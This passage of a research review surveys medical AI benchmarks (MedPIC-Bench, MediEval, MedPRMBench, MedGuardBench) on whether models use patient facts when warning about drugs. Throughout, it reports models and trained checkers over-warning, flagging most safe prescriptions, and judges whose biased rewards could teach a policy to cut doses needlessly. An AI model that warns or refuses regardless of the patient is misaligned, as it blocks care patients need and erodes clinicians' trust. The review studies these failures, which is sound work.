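| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 44.8 | 63.4 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 67.6 | 51.4 | 76.1 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Mean of all 28 | 63.6 | 45.1 | 57.7 | 37.1 | 20.0 |

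The last column is pair accuracy, the share of the 89 linked pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly. It is the most useful of these measures for the same reason that joint scoring was useful for preference reversals. A model that flags tramadol for every older patient, regardless of clearance, gets no pairs right, and neither does a model that always answers "none of the above". Guessing helps very little, because five options allow 31 non-empty selections.

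A model can do well on the other measures and still fail most pairs. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, was the best of all 28 models at raising warnings, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a test made up only of patients at risk would have ranked it first. But it got both questions right in fewer than a quarter of the pairs. HealthGPT-Pro-4B, a small medical model, had the smallest drop from fixed to counterfactual cases, 4.3 points, but only because it did badly on both. It solved 11.2% of pairs.

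Pair accuracy can't distinguish a model that keeps giving a warning when it no longer applies from one that never learned the rule, since both fail. To tell them apart, Hou and colleagues looked at 67 pairs in which one patient needed a warning and the other didn't. When a model got only one patient right, it was more than twice as often the patient who needed the warning as the one who didn't. This held for medical, general and proprietary models.

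Some of the imbalance may come from the question format. When a question is worded "which of these drugs should be avoided?", a model may tend not to choose "none of the above", whatever it has inferred about the patient. The benchmark doesn't separate this tendency from a failure to withdraw the warning. Asking a model to compare two fixed answers would largely avoid the problem.

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro at raising warnings and 50 points more accurate at withdrawing them, which eliminated the imbalance. But GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table, and its accuracy at withdrawing warnings was 42.6%, down from 61.8%. There were only about 70 questions of each kind, so small differences between models mean little, but that drop is about 13 questions. Developers have since released newer models, which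 appear to have no published MedPIC-Bench scores yet. Given how much Gemini improved between versions, the averages for the 28 models are probably a poor guide to the best current systems.

### Which patient facts cause trouble

Accuracy on the counterfactual questions depended heavily on the kind of fact that changed:

| Patient fact | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy status | 84.5 |
| Kidney or dose threshold | 51.5 |
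| Age threshold | 46.8 |
| Drug interaction | 39.1 |
| Several clinical facts combined | 37.7 |
| Presence of a condition | 30.0 |

Pregnancy is an explicit yes-or-no fact that texts about drugs often mention, so a model can do well by associating "pregnant" with a familiar list of dangerous drugs. Many of the harder rules are exceptions to a warning, as when severe acute pain makes an opioid acceptable despite a history of falls. The low score for conditions is a concern for patients with several illnesses, because their treatment depends on many such rules at once. A benchmark with mostly pregnancy questions would make the same models look far more reliable.

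Medical training improved performance but didn't reduce the imbalance between raising warnings and withdrawing them. Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B are the same size and from the same family, so comparing them is fairer than comparing medical and general models as groups. MedGemma was about 22 points better at each task, so the gap between the tasks was almost the same, at 43.2 points for Gemma and 43.7 for MedGemma. Hou and colleagues suggest that medical training may strengthen the association between a drug and its risk without teaching the model when the rule stops applying. They propose that models recheck the condition that triggers the warning before giving a final answer, but they didn't test this.

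### Checking statements against hospital records

MedPIC-Bench's patients are invented, and each short vignette states the decisive fact plainly. Hospital records are longer and messier. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025), which appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, uses 2,015 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified hospital records. A model receives parts of a discharge summary and one medical statement. It has to decide whether the statement is true in general and whether the record supports it for this patient.

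Suppose that the patient takes omeprazole for acid reflux and atenolol for high blood pressure. The four classes then look like this:

| | Supported by the record | Not supported by the record |
|---|---|---|
| True | Omeprazole treats reflux | Antacids treat reflux |
| False | Atenolol treats reflux | Insulin treats reflux |

"Supported" is a loose word for the false statement about atenolol. It means only that both atenolol and reflux appear in the record.

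Qu and Färber generated statements like these by mapping the diagnoses, procedures and drugs in each record to a shared medical vocabulary and following links of up to three steps, such as from lisinopril to its drug class and from the class to hypertension. They produced the other classes by swapping a drug or disease for a related one, a distant one or another from the same record. This gave 37,144 samples. Two medically trained reviewers agreed on the labels for 194 of 200 samples, and all six disagreements were over whether a statement was true but missing from the record or false but built from it.

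Thirteen open models, each fine-tuned on the task, classified between 59.3% and 73.9% of the test samples correctly. Llama 3.3 70B did best, but it still labelled 21.2% of the true but unsupported statements as supported (the range across models was 20.5% to 40.9%) and accepted 21.1% of the false statements built from the record as true and supported (15.3% to 31.6%). Three models trained on medical text did no better overall than the general ones.

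GPT-5, without fine-tuning, got 45.7% right and never correctly classified a false statement. However, its reported figures are inconsistent. If its recall was zero on two of the four classes, it would need to average 93% on the other two to reach the reported average of 46.7%. But it mislabelled at least 19.3% of one of those, so its recall on the other would have to exceed 100%. The result is best treated as a rough sign that GPT-5 struggled with an unfamiliar labelling scheme.

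Qu and Färber also trained models on preference pairs from the same data, using a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Write S for the margin by which the model favours the right statement over the wrong one, relative to a reference copy of the model. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(S) + λS² if S is negative, and −ln σ(S) otherwise.

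The extra term penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. With λ = 0.5, a margin of −1 gives a loss of about 1.8 and a margin of −3 gives about 7.5, compared with 1.3 and 3.0 under ordinary DPO. The best training pairs contrasted a true statement that the record supported with a true statement that it didn't. Training on these pairs with the extra term raised accuracy from 67.8% to 76.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.7% to 70.7% for Qwen3-8B, while ordinary DPO on the same pairs lowered it for both. Every other choice of pairs also lowered Qwen's accuracy, so the contrast in the training data mattered as much as the loss.

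MediEval changes the statement and keeps the patient fixed, whereas MedPIC-Bench does the reverse. An unsupported statement isn't necessarily bad advice, since the patient on omeprazole could well take an antacid. Only 1,250 of its 37,144 samples involve a contraindication. MediEval therefore gives useful evidence about whether models check a real record, but not about whether they would withdraw a warning because of what is in that record.

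### What this means for AI judges

A model that can't answer a question correctly may also misjudge other models' answers to it. If it keeps the tramadol warning at a clearance of 52, it may mark down an answer that correctly leaves the dose unchanged. But grading could be easier than answering, because a judge has a particular answer to check, may have a rubric or reference solution, and often needs only to pick the better of two drafts rather than find the exact set of unsafe drugs among five options. A fluent argument for the wrong answer might still persuade it.

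The comparison between MedGemma and Gemma comes out the other way when the models act as judges. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 correct runs by AI agents or scripts in a simulated record system and made 416 copies, each with one clinical error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six AI judges assessed the correct and faulty runs separately. Ghafouri scored them by

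Δ = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the correct run flagged) / all pairs.

A judge that flags everything scores zero. When the judges could read the full run, including the records and the agent's reasoning, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.81 and MedGemma 27B scored 0.73. MedGemma failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge flagged all nine. So a model's score for answering medication questions is a poor basis for choosing it as a judge.

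The judges also sometimes mentioned a problem without acting on it. Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe", and nine acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. This resembles the tramadol response, except that here the judge was too lenient. Judges that saw only the task and the final answer, without the record, flagged 56% of correct runs, while judges that saw the full run flagged 6% to 8%.

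When a drug calls for caution, a judge can miss the caution or wrongly reject the drug. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models check treatment recommendations for 500 synthetic lung cancer patients. In 60 cases the drug suited the tumour, but the patient was frail or had already had extensive treatment, so the correct label was "partially supported". The models mislabelled 83.3% to 100% of these cases, depending on the prompt and model. With a detailed checklist, GPT-4o called 31 of them fully supported and 29 unsupported. The study tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are old, but the cases show why a judge needs more labels than "safe" and "unsafe".

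Changing the facts and running the judge again is better than relying on its explanations, which are unreliable. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a way to do this for models that match patients to clinical trials. When a model rejects a patient, a second model makes the smallest edits to the patient's chart that remove the stated reasons. After a check on the edits, the first model assesses the new chart. If it still rejects the patient, its stated reasons didn't fully account for the decision. The same procedure could test whether an AI judge marks down tramadol because of the patient's kidneys or just because the answer mentions tramadol.

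Over-warning can be the safer mistake. If a pharmacist reviews each flag, an unnecessary warning about ibuprofen may take a minute to dismiss, while a missed one may lead to a bleeding ulcer. But people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians' override rates can exceed 90%. The consequences also depend on how forcefully the system intervenes. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that in one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while simple reminders stopped 1.0%. An unnecessary mandatory alert can therefore keep a patient from getting a drug they need, such as an opioid for a broken hip.

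During training, no pharmacist checks the judge's rewards before the policy learns from them. Suppose a policy writes four drafts for the man with a clearance of 52, two with the usual tramadol dose and two with a reduced one. A judge that keeps the warning gives the reduced doses higher rewards, so GRPO makes them more likely. The same rewards would be correct for a patient with a clearance of 24. Trained on both patients, the policy learns to reduce tramadol regardless of kidney function.

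## Scoring each step of medical reasoning: whether reward models notice ignored patient facts

A 45-year-old woman may have a blood clot in her lung, and her doctor wants a CT scan with contrast dye. The dye can cause allergic reactions and may harm kidneys that already work badly. Her last kidney test was three months ago. One chain of reasoning includes a new kidney test and a question about past reactions to contrast before it recommends the scan. Another includes only the fact that she has no known allergies before it makes the same recommendation. A reward based only on the recommendation is the same for both, so training on it does not favor the checks. The trained policy could then skip them for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

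A process reward model can mark down the step that skips the checks. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, tested how well medical reward models and AI judges do this. The CT case is a sample error from the instructions they used to build the benchmark. (In an emergency, a doctor might well scan without waiting for a blood test, so even this label is open to argument.)

### Labelling the steps

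Training a process reward model requires a label for every step, and having doctors write them is expensive. Developers often have a language model continue the reasoning several times from each step instead, then label the step by whether any continuation reaches the right final answer, or by how many do. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Med-PRM* that this gives bad labels to sound early steps when a question is so hard that the continuations fail anyway. For ignored patient facts, giving good labels to bad steps is the more serious mistake. Almost any continuation of the careless chain still recommends the CT scan, so the step that skips the kidney test gets a good label.

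Yun and colleagues instead had a large language model judge each step directly. It saw the question, the correct answer and passages that a search system had retrieved from medical literature and guidelines. They sampled 16 chains of reasoning per question, mostly for 10,178 medical exam questions, and filtered them. They then used the labels to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The resulting reward model, Med-PRM, also reads retrieved passages and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. A chain's score is that of its worst step:

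score of a chain = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K).

A chain whose four steps score 0.9, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9 gets the lowest of these scores, 0.2, however good its conclusion. On hard questions, the language model's labels correlated with experts' labels at 0.71, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for the two versions of the shortcut, but this comparison used only three questions.

### How the benchmark inserts errors

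Zheng and colleagues used seven collections of medical questions. One comes with reasoning written by experts. For the other six, language models wrote the reasoning, and the researchers kept only reasoning chains that reached the correct answer. They also dropped questions that GPT-4o-mini usually got right. Language models then inserted errors into a copy of each chain, following instructions for 14 types of error, and a script compared the two versions to find which steps had changed.

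Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the results, and in nearly every case a second doctor checked the first one's work. They judged the original, supposedly correct reasoning to be wrong in 12.2% of the records. On a shared set of 1,000 cases, two doctors independently agreed on 84.7% of the step labels. The team adopted a doctor's corrections only if at least two of three language models supported them. Otherwise it dropped the case, which removed 1,600 of about 15,000. In some of the dropped cases, the doctor may have been right and the models wrong, and those cases would have been especially useful for testing AI judges.

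The finished test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct chain and one altered chain, and 113,910 labelled steps in total. Another 6,870 questions are for training. Three of the error types bear most directly on the patient:

- Contextual applicability: a step ignores the patient's context and applies knowledge that is right for someone else, such as an adult dose for a child.
- Safety awareness: the chain lacks a safety check or overlooks a danger, such as high-dose ibuprofen or a similar painkiller for someone on warfarin.
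- Prerequisite sensitivity: the chain skips something that has to come first, such as the kidney test before the CT scan.

The error types aren't sharply separated, and no single type covers every ignored patient fact. For example, recommending amoxicillin despite a recorded penicillin allergy counts as an error of "evidence-based soundness", the type for wrong medical facts and misapplied evidence.

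### Catching wrong steps and accepting right ones

The benchmark's main measure, PRMScore, gives equal weight to finding wrong steps and recognising correct ones:

PRMScore = ½ F1(wrong steps) + ½ F1(correct steps).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, recall is the share of wrong steps that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. About 37 of every 100 steps in the altered chains are wrong. A model that accepts every step scores 38.5, and flipping a coin for each step would score about 49.

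The table shows some of the results on the altered chains, as percentages. The last two models are process reward models, and the rest are AI judges.

| Model | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 39.9 | 75.8 | 57.9 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7 | 96.4 | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
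| Med-PRM | 83.8 | 39.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark | 75.7 | 95.2 | 86.6 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the 20 AI judges, though newer models have since replaced it. QwQ-32B flags more wrong steps than any other model in the table only because it flags nearly every step. The medical model Meditron3-8B accepts almost all of them.

Med-PRM also flags far too many steps. In every 100 steps, it catches about 31 of the 37 wrong ones but also flags 38 of the 63 correct ones, so most of its flags are mistakes. The test may somewhat understate how well Med-PRM can do. Med-PRM was trained to score steps using retrieved passages, but Zheng and colleagues describe giving it reasoning in their own model's format and don't mention such passages. They also used a fixed cutoff of 0.5, and a different one might have worked better.

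The best result came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on the benchmark's training questions. Fine-tuning raised its score to 86.6, from 57.5 when it was used as an AI judge. The fine-tuned model flagged about 28 of the 37 wrong steps and only 3 of the 63 correct ones, and it raised a false alarm in 2.0% of the unaltered chains. The same process produced the errors in the training and test sets, so the model would probably score lower on errors from another source.

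The doctors' review also improved the models. Over three training runs each, models trained on reviewed data caught an average of 76.7% of the wrong steps, compared with 70.1% for models trained on unreviewed data. They also raised false alarms in fewer of the correct chains, 2.1% compared with 5.6%.

### Missing checks are the hardest to catch

The trained model's recall varies widely by type of error:

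| Type of error | Wrong steps in the test | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or calculation | 904 | 97.5 |
| Invented finding | 3,888 | 86.4 |
| Contextual applicability | 1,264 | 81.0 |
| Safety awareness | 1,900 | 68.8 |
| Evidence-based soundness | 7,248 | 67.2 |
| Missing prerequisite | 1,124 | 53.4 |

This is probably because a wrong dose appears in the text, while a missing kidney test doesn't. To detect the omission, the model must have learned that the test should come before the scan and then check whether any step mentions it. The model is better at detecting advice meant for another kind of patient, but it still misses about one such step in five.

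More training examples of an error can help the model catch it much more often. Zheng and colleagues trained two versions of the model on 5,450 questions each. They removed every chain with a missed safety check from one training set. They removed the same number of chains from the other set, matched for source, severity, length and number of errors, which left 1,416 chains with missed safety checks. The model trained on those examples caught 20.2 percentage points more of the missed checks in the test, while wrongly flagging only 1.6 percentage points more of the correct chains. A similar experiment with missing prerequisites raised recall by 7.4 points, so examples alone may not solve that problem. Many of the chains contain several types of error, so the gains may come partly from examples of other errors.

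These gains barely affected the overall score, PRMScore, which rose by 0.6 points in the safety experiment and didn't change in the other. A developer who chose training data by PRMScore alone could discard the examples that train a model to detect missing safety checks.

### Swapping in another patient's question

High recall doesn't prove that the model checks each step against the facts about the patient. Zheng and colleagues tested whether it does by keeping every chain of reasoning but replacing the question with another of about the same length from the same collection. The trained model gave 96.7% of the steps the same verdict as before. Their figures imply about 98% for the correct chains alone.

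Some of that stability is reasonable. A general statement about how a drug works is true for any patient, and a step that was wrong for the first patient may well be wrong for the second. But the model should flag a step that cites the first patient's potassium level when the question is about someone else. It apparently seldom does. This is surprising because the model catches 86.4% of invented findings, and only the question shows whether a finding is invented. The model may be relying on other signs, such as the wording of a step or a conflict with the rest of the chain. Mao and colleagues saw much the same result when they shuffled a general reward model's prompts.

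Swapping the whole question is a crude test. A more precise test would use counterfactual pairs, which keep the reasoning chain the same and change one patient fact, such as the woman's kidney function, with a correct label for every step in both versions. The benchmark has no such pairs. It keeps the patient the same and changes the reasoning, so a model can score well by learning to recognize altered reasoning.

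Inserted errors are partly recognisable from their wording. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of single steps, without the question or the rest of the chain. They matched wrong and correct steps for length and position. Given one wrong step and one correct step, the classifier would identify which was which about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained reward model also caught more errors in chains written by experts (81.3%) than in chains written by language models (69.1%). One possible explanation is that an error written by a model stands out among sentences written by a person. If so, the lower figure better indicates how the reward model would perform on a policy's drafts, which are written entirely by a model.

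Errors that models make on their own could therefore be harder to catch than inserted ones. They could also be easier, because the models had instructions to make each inserted omission look natural, and an unintended omission may be more obvious. Zheng and colleagues suggest having doctors label models' unintended errors, which would show how well the results apply to them.

### Using step scores to choose an answer

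Besides finding wrong steps, developers want a reward model to pick the best of several drafts. Zheng and colleagues had three policies write 64 chains of reasoning for each question in two sets of medical exam questions. Picking the chain with the highest score was less accurate than a majority vote over the final answers in five of the six combinations of policy and question set. In the worst case, accuracy was 70.1% with the scores and 75.8% with the vote. Weighting each vote by its chain's score beat plain voting in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but only the largest gain was statistically clear.

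Med-PRM did better at choosing answers in its developers' tests, despite its poor PRMScore. With 64 chains from Llama 3.1 8B on one of the same exam sets, Yun and colleagues got 74.9% from majority voting, 77.0% from the top-scoring chain and 78.2% from weighted voting. The two teams sampled their chains separately, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that how well a reward model labels inserted errors is a poor predictor of how well it chooses answers.

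Majority voting has an advantage here because the mistakes in individual chains partly cancel out, whereas the top-scoring chain out of 64 may be one whose mistakes the scorer missed. But voting needs answers that a program can count, such as options A to D, and most medical advice is free text. Voting also fails when most chains contain the same mistake. If 40 of 64 chains recommend ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, ibuprofen wins the vote, and only a scorer that takes the warfarin into account can correct it.

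Little evidence yet shows what happens when a policy learns from these scores. Yun and colleagues used Med-PRM to select good chains and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. The fine-tuned model's single answers were right 67.2% of the time on average, compared with 68.8% for the original model. With weighted voting over 64 chains, it reached 79.2%, one point more than the original model with the same voting. So the benefit came almost entirely from using many chains, which takes far more compute per answer.

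### Questions about medical images

For models that take both images and text, the evidence concerns whole answers. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,026 questions about medical images across 13 organ systems. Twelve models wrote answers, and the researchers drew two at random for each question. Three general practitioners then chose the better answer on six measures, including accuracy, relevance and overall quality.

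Ding and colleagues asked 32 models to make the same choices. Even the best proprietary models agreed with the doctors only moderately well, and medical models such as HuatuoGPT-Vision hardly beat chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, scored 65.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. Fine-tuning on similar comparisons improved the results substantially. The models tested are now old, with GPT-4o and o1 among the strongest, so current ones may do much better. Each pair of answers comes with only one image and one question, so a scorer could do well without looking at the image.

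## Training a prescription checker on patient profiles

In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained open language models to judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. Each trained model, or checker, reads a patient profile and a prescription and writes a verdict. The checkers aren't reward models, and the researchers didn't use their verdicts to train a policy. In one stage of the checkers' own training, code computed a rule-based reward by comparing their answers with known labels.

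The patient profile has 20 fields, including age, kidney and liver function, allergies, current medicines and the past day's food. The prescription gives the diagnosis, drug, dose and duration. The checker writes out its reasoning, then answers yes or no for 17 kinds of risk, such as a drug interaction, bleeding or harm in pregnancy. The verdict is "safe" only if every answer is no. In one case, a 72-year-old man takes aspirin every day and warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. The correct answers are yes for drug interaction and bleeding, so the warfarin prescription is unsafe for him.

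### Safe cases that look risky

Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the 5,001 cases. It worked through 87 common drugs one at a time, using only restrictions documented in the drug references Drugs.com and DrugBank. Of the cases, 53.2% are unsafe, and most of those involve two or three risks.

If every safe case described a healthy person, a checker could do well by flagging anyone with a medical history. About half the safe cases therefore look risky. The patient may have mildly impaired kidneys that don't require a lower dose, or take a drug that doesn't interact with the prescription but belongs to the same class as one that does. These cases serve the same purpose as the levothyroxine control for warfarin, but they aren't counterfactual pairs because the patients differ in many ways.

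Khosravi and colleagues split the data by drug, with 65 drugs for training, 11 for validation and 11 for the final test. The training data has no cases for the test drugs, so a checker can't pass by memorising them. But the split was random, and the list contains close relatives such as ibuprofen and naproxen, so a test drug may have a near equivalent in the training data. The underlying models' earlier training also included text about common drugs. The test is therefore a better measure of whether the checking carries over to another drug than of how a checker would handle a drug that is new to the underlying model.

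Five medical students reviewed 507 cases, about 10% of the total, and first labelled them without seeing the existing labels. Agreement was 0.98 for the verdict and averaged 0.84 for the 17 risks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels for most of the remaining cases depend on a language model and automatic checks.

### Imitation, a written check and a reward

Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the correct labels and wrote an explanation for each case. It named the profile fact behind each risk that applied and briefly explained why each other risk did not apply. The checkers learned to produce these explanations along with the labels.

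Khosravi and colleagues then tried two further methods, each starting from the SFT model. They never combined them.

The first, called Context Unrolling, trains the checker to write a more structured check before its verdict. The checker writes what the doctor is prescribing and for whom, then the relevant facts about the drug and dose, then how the patient's details affect them. For each of the 17 risks, it writes the evidence before the yes or no, because a language model writes from beginning to end and evidence that comes after the answer can't influence it.

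The second method is GRPO with a rule-based reward. Training focuses on cases where eight sampled answers disagreed or were all wrong, plus about 1,000 added hard cases, some of which change a single patient fact. The researchers made two changes to GRPO. They divided by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch instead of the group, so tiny differences within one group count for less. And when all eight answers to a case agreed but fell short of the maximum reward, the researchers replaced the worst with a reference answer, because a group with equal rewards provides no training signal.

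The reward for an answer is

R = 0.5V + γC + B − Ω.

- V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- C is credit for the risk flags. In a case with one decisive risk, it is 1.5 for getting that flag right plus up to 0.5 for the rest. In other cases, it is 1.5 times the F1 score of the raised flags, which counts as 1 if a safe patient gets no flags.
- γ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0.25 if it is wrong, so good flags can't make up for a bad verdict.
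- B adds 0.2 for answering all 17 risk questions and 0.3 for success on a kind of risk that the model had found hard in validation.
- Ω is the sum of the penalties: 1.0 for passing an unsafe prescription, 0.3 for each wrongly raised flag, another 0.3 if the verdict and the flags disagree, and at most 0.1 if the answer is too long.

If the prescription is ibuprofen and kidney disease is the only risk, a fully correct answer scores 0.5 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.7, excluding the bonus for hard risks. Calling the prescription safe, with no flags, scores 0.125 + 0.2 − 1.0, or about −0.7. For a healthy adult, the correct answer scores 2.2 and a false kidney warning scores −0.1. Missing the danger therefore lowers the score by about 3.4 points, and a false alarm lowers it by 2.3. If the checker can't distinguish the two kinds of patient, warning scores higher on average once the chance of kidney disease exceeds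 about 41%.

The reward therefore somewhat favours warning. Khosravi and colleagues set its weights by hand. They added the penalties for missed dangers and wrong flags after an early version started missing unsafe cases and raising flags indiscriminately.

### Unsafe recall and false alarms

Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe prescriptions that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe prescriptions that it flags. The table gives both as percentages for some of the models, with recall first.

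| Model | Before training | After SFT | SFT, then written check | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 / 10.0 | 98.4 / 24.6 | 97.1 / 17.1 | 95.5 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8 / 47.7 | 97.4 / 16.0 | 97.4 / 9.7 | 97.4 / 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.5 / 28.0 | 96.3 / 16.9 | 96.6 / 10.9 | 98.4 / 28.3 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 89.1 / 56.4 | 95.3 / 15.4 | 96.6 / 16.9 | 98.4 / 40.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.5 / 0.0 | 87.1 / 3.7 | 95.8 / 14.6 | 98.8 / 12.8 |
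| MedGemma-4B | 92.3 / 38.6 | 97.9 / 26.0 | 97.4 / 17.4 | 98.2 / 16.3 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B caught nearly all the unsafe prescriptions, but it also flagged almost half the safe ones. SFT cut its false alarms from 167 to 56 of the 350 safe test cases, and the written check cut them to 34. Over the same steps, the number of unsafe prescriptions it missed fell from 16 to 10 of 379. So most of the improvement came from flagging fewer safe prescriptions.

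Before training, Qwen3-4B had the opposite problem. It raised few false alarms but missed a quarter of the dangers. SFT increased both its recall and its false alarms, so judging it by false alarms alone would make the training look harmful.

The written check reduced false alarms for nine of the twelve trained models. Experiments with Qwen3-4B suggest that the writing itself helps. An extra round of ordinary SFT left false alarms at 26.3%, and putting the check in the prompt for the model to read left them at 24.9%. Training the model to write its own check cut them to 17.1%. The new answer format may account for some of the gain, as Khosravi and colleagues acknowledge.

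GRPO gave mixed results. It helped most with allergies, where linking the allergy to the drug can take several steps: an allergy to penicillin can make a cephalosporin, a related antibiotic, risky. For Qwen3-8B, the F1 score on allergy and adverse-reaction risks rose from 43.7 to 68.7. But false alarms increased for seven of the twelve models. After GRPO, ShieldGemma-2B caught 12 more unsafe prescriptions than after SFT but wrongly flagged 86 more safe ones. The same reward reduced false alarms for Qwen3-4B, so the leaning towards warnings can't fully explain the increase in other models.

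Even the better checkers would produce mostly false alarms when unsafe prescriptions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 prescriptions were unsafe, Qwen3-8B with the written check would flag about 49 of them and about 92 of the 950 safe ones.

### Removing and shuffling the profile

To find out whether the gains came from patient information, Khosravi and colleagues trained a second version of each of six models in the same way, but left all patient details out of both the training and the test. These versions were 12.0 to 20.0 percentage points less accurate, and their false-alarm rates were 12.1 to 39.7 points higher. They still caught most unsafe prescriptions, but they did so by flagging many safe ones as well.

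The comparison probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the twins had to imitate explanations that mention patient facts they couldn't see, which is impossible. They might have done better with explanations suited to their inputs.

The twins also show which risks a checker can predict without the profile. Their F1 scores were between 85 and 95 for pregnancy and breastfeeding risk, presumably because the diagnosis or the drug often indicates the risk, but only 19 to 32 for allergies and adverse reactions. A high score on pregnancy cases is therefore weak evidence that a checker uses the profile. Pregnancy was also the easiest kind of patient fact in MedPIC-Bench.

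In another test, Khosravi and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and changed only the profile, either leaving it blank or substituting another patient's. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy first and its false-alarm rate second.

| Profile in the prompt | Before training | After SFT | SFT, then written check | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | 75.5 / 47.7 | 90.9 / 16.0 | 94.0 / 9.7 | 91.1 / 15.7 |
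| Blank | 74.9 / 48.9 | 79.0 / 41.7 | 85.9 / 29.8 | 86.6 / 26.0 |
| Another patient's | 65.6 / 74.6 | 71.7 / 56.3 | 82.8 / 36.6 | 79.3 / 39.7 |

Blanking the patient profile and swapping it both hurt the trained checkers. Blanking it barely affected the untrained model, but swapping it raised that model's false alarms from 47.7% to 74.6%, so the untrained model doesn't ignore the profile.

The untrained model may have done almost as well with a blank profile because the prompt still contained the key facts. Each case includes a short clinical summary, which the blank-profile version apparently keeps. For the man on warfarin, the summary gives his age, his heart condition and the aspirin. When the researchers removed every mention of a patient, the untrained model's recall fell from 95.8% to 76.1%. That drop weakens their conclusion that models make little use of patient details without special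 training.

The shuffled profiles show that a checker is sensitive to the patient's details, but not that it uses them correctly. Suppose ibuprofen is unsafe for the original patient because of kidney disease, and the substituted patient has healthy kidneys. A good checker should now answer "safe". Khosravi and colleagues kept the original labels, so that answer would count as a mistake. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from correct answers being marked wrong.

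The recall figures are less encouraging. Many dangers should disappear when the patient is swapped, so a good checker should flag fewer of the originally unsafe cases, but the SFT version of Qwen3-8B still flagged 97.6% of them. It may have picked up the original danger from the clinical summary, if that stayed in the prompt, or it may have flagged most combinations that looked odd. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing one fact at a time and updating the labels, which Hou and colleagues did in MedPIC-Bench and Khosravi and colleagues leave to future work.

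### The same checkers on real patients

The trained checkers did much worse on data from real people. Khosravi and colleagues took 538 reports of suspected side effects from the US Food and Drug Administration, 600 prescriptions from a national health survey and 480 from hospital records. They labelled the data with fixed rules based on sources such as the Beers Criteria and a database of drug interactions. Across the three sets, the checkers flagged 71% to 98% of the prescriptions that the rules counted as safe.

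Qwen3-8B with the written check flagged 86%, 81% and 93% of the safe prescriptions in the three sets. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe and on safe cases, was 56.0%, 57.5% and 51.7%, compared with 50% for a checker that always gives the same verdict. Training made some models' verdicts worse. For example, Qwen3-4B's balanced accuracy on the side-effect reports fell from 71.7% to 53.2% after SFT.

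Training made the checkers much better at identifying the kind of risk. Across the three sets, Qwen3-8B flagged the right kind for 7% of unsafe patients before training and 89% after training with the written check. But it raised an average of 2.7 flags for each of these patients, and only 35% of its flags matched the rules.

The rules record only the most decisive risks, so some of the extra flags are probably justified. The "safe" side-effect reports come from people who had a suspected but non-serious reaction. Khosravi and colleagues therefore treat the false-alarm rates as upper limits.

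A fourth set pairs drugs from the interaction database and gives every pair the same healthy patient. On this set, Qwen3-8B with the written check flagged only 4.8% of the harmless pairs, but its reported accuracy implies that it caught only about 16% of the moderate and major interactions. It flagged nearly everything for real patients and very little for a healthy one, which suggests that it was responding more to how ill the patient looked than to whether the illness mattered for the drug. Khosravi and colleagues suspect that their simpler synthetic profiles led models to equate patient detail with risk. That may be right, but the real profiles had fewer completed fields, so the cause could be something more specific, such as a long list of medicines.

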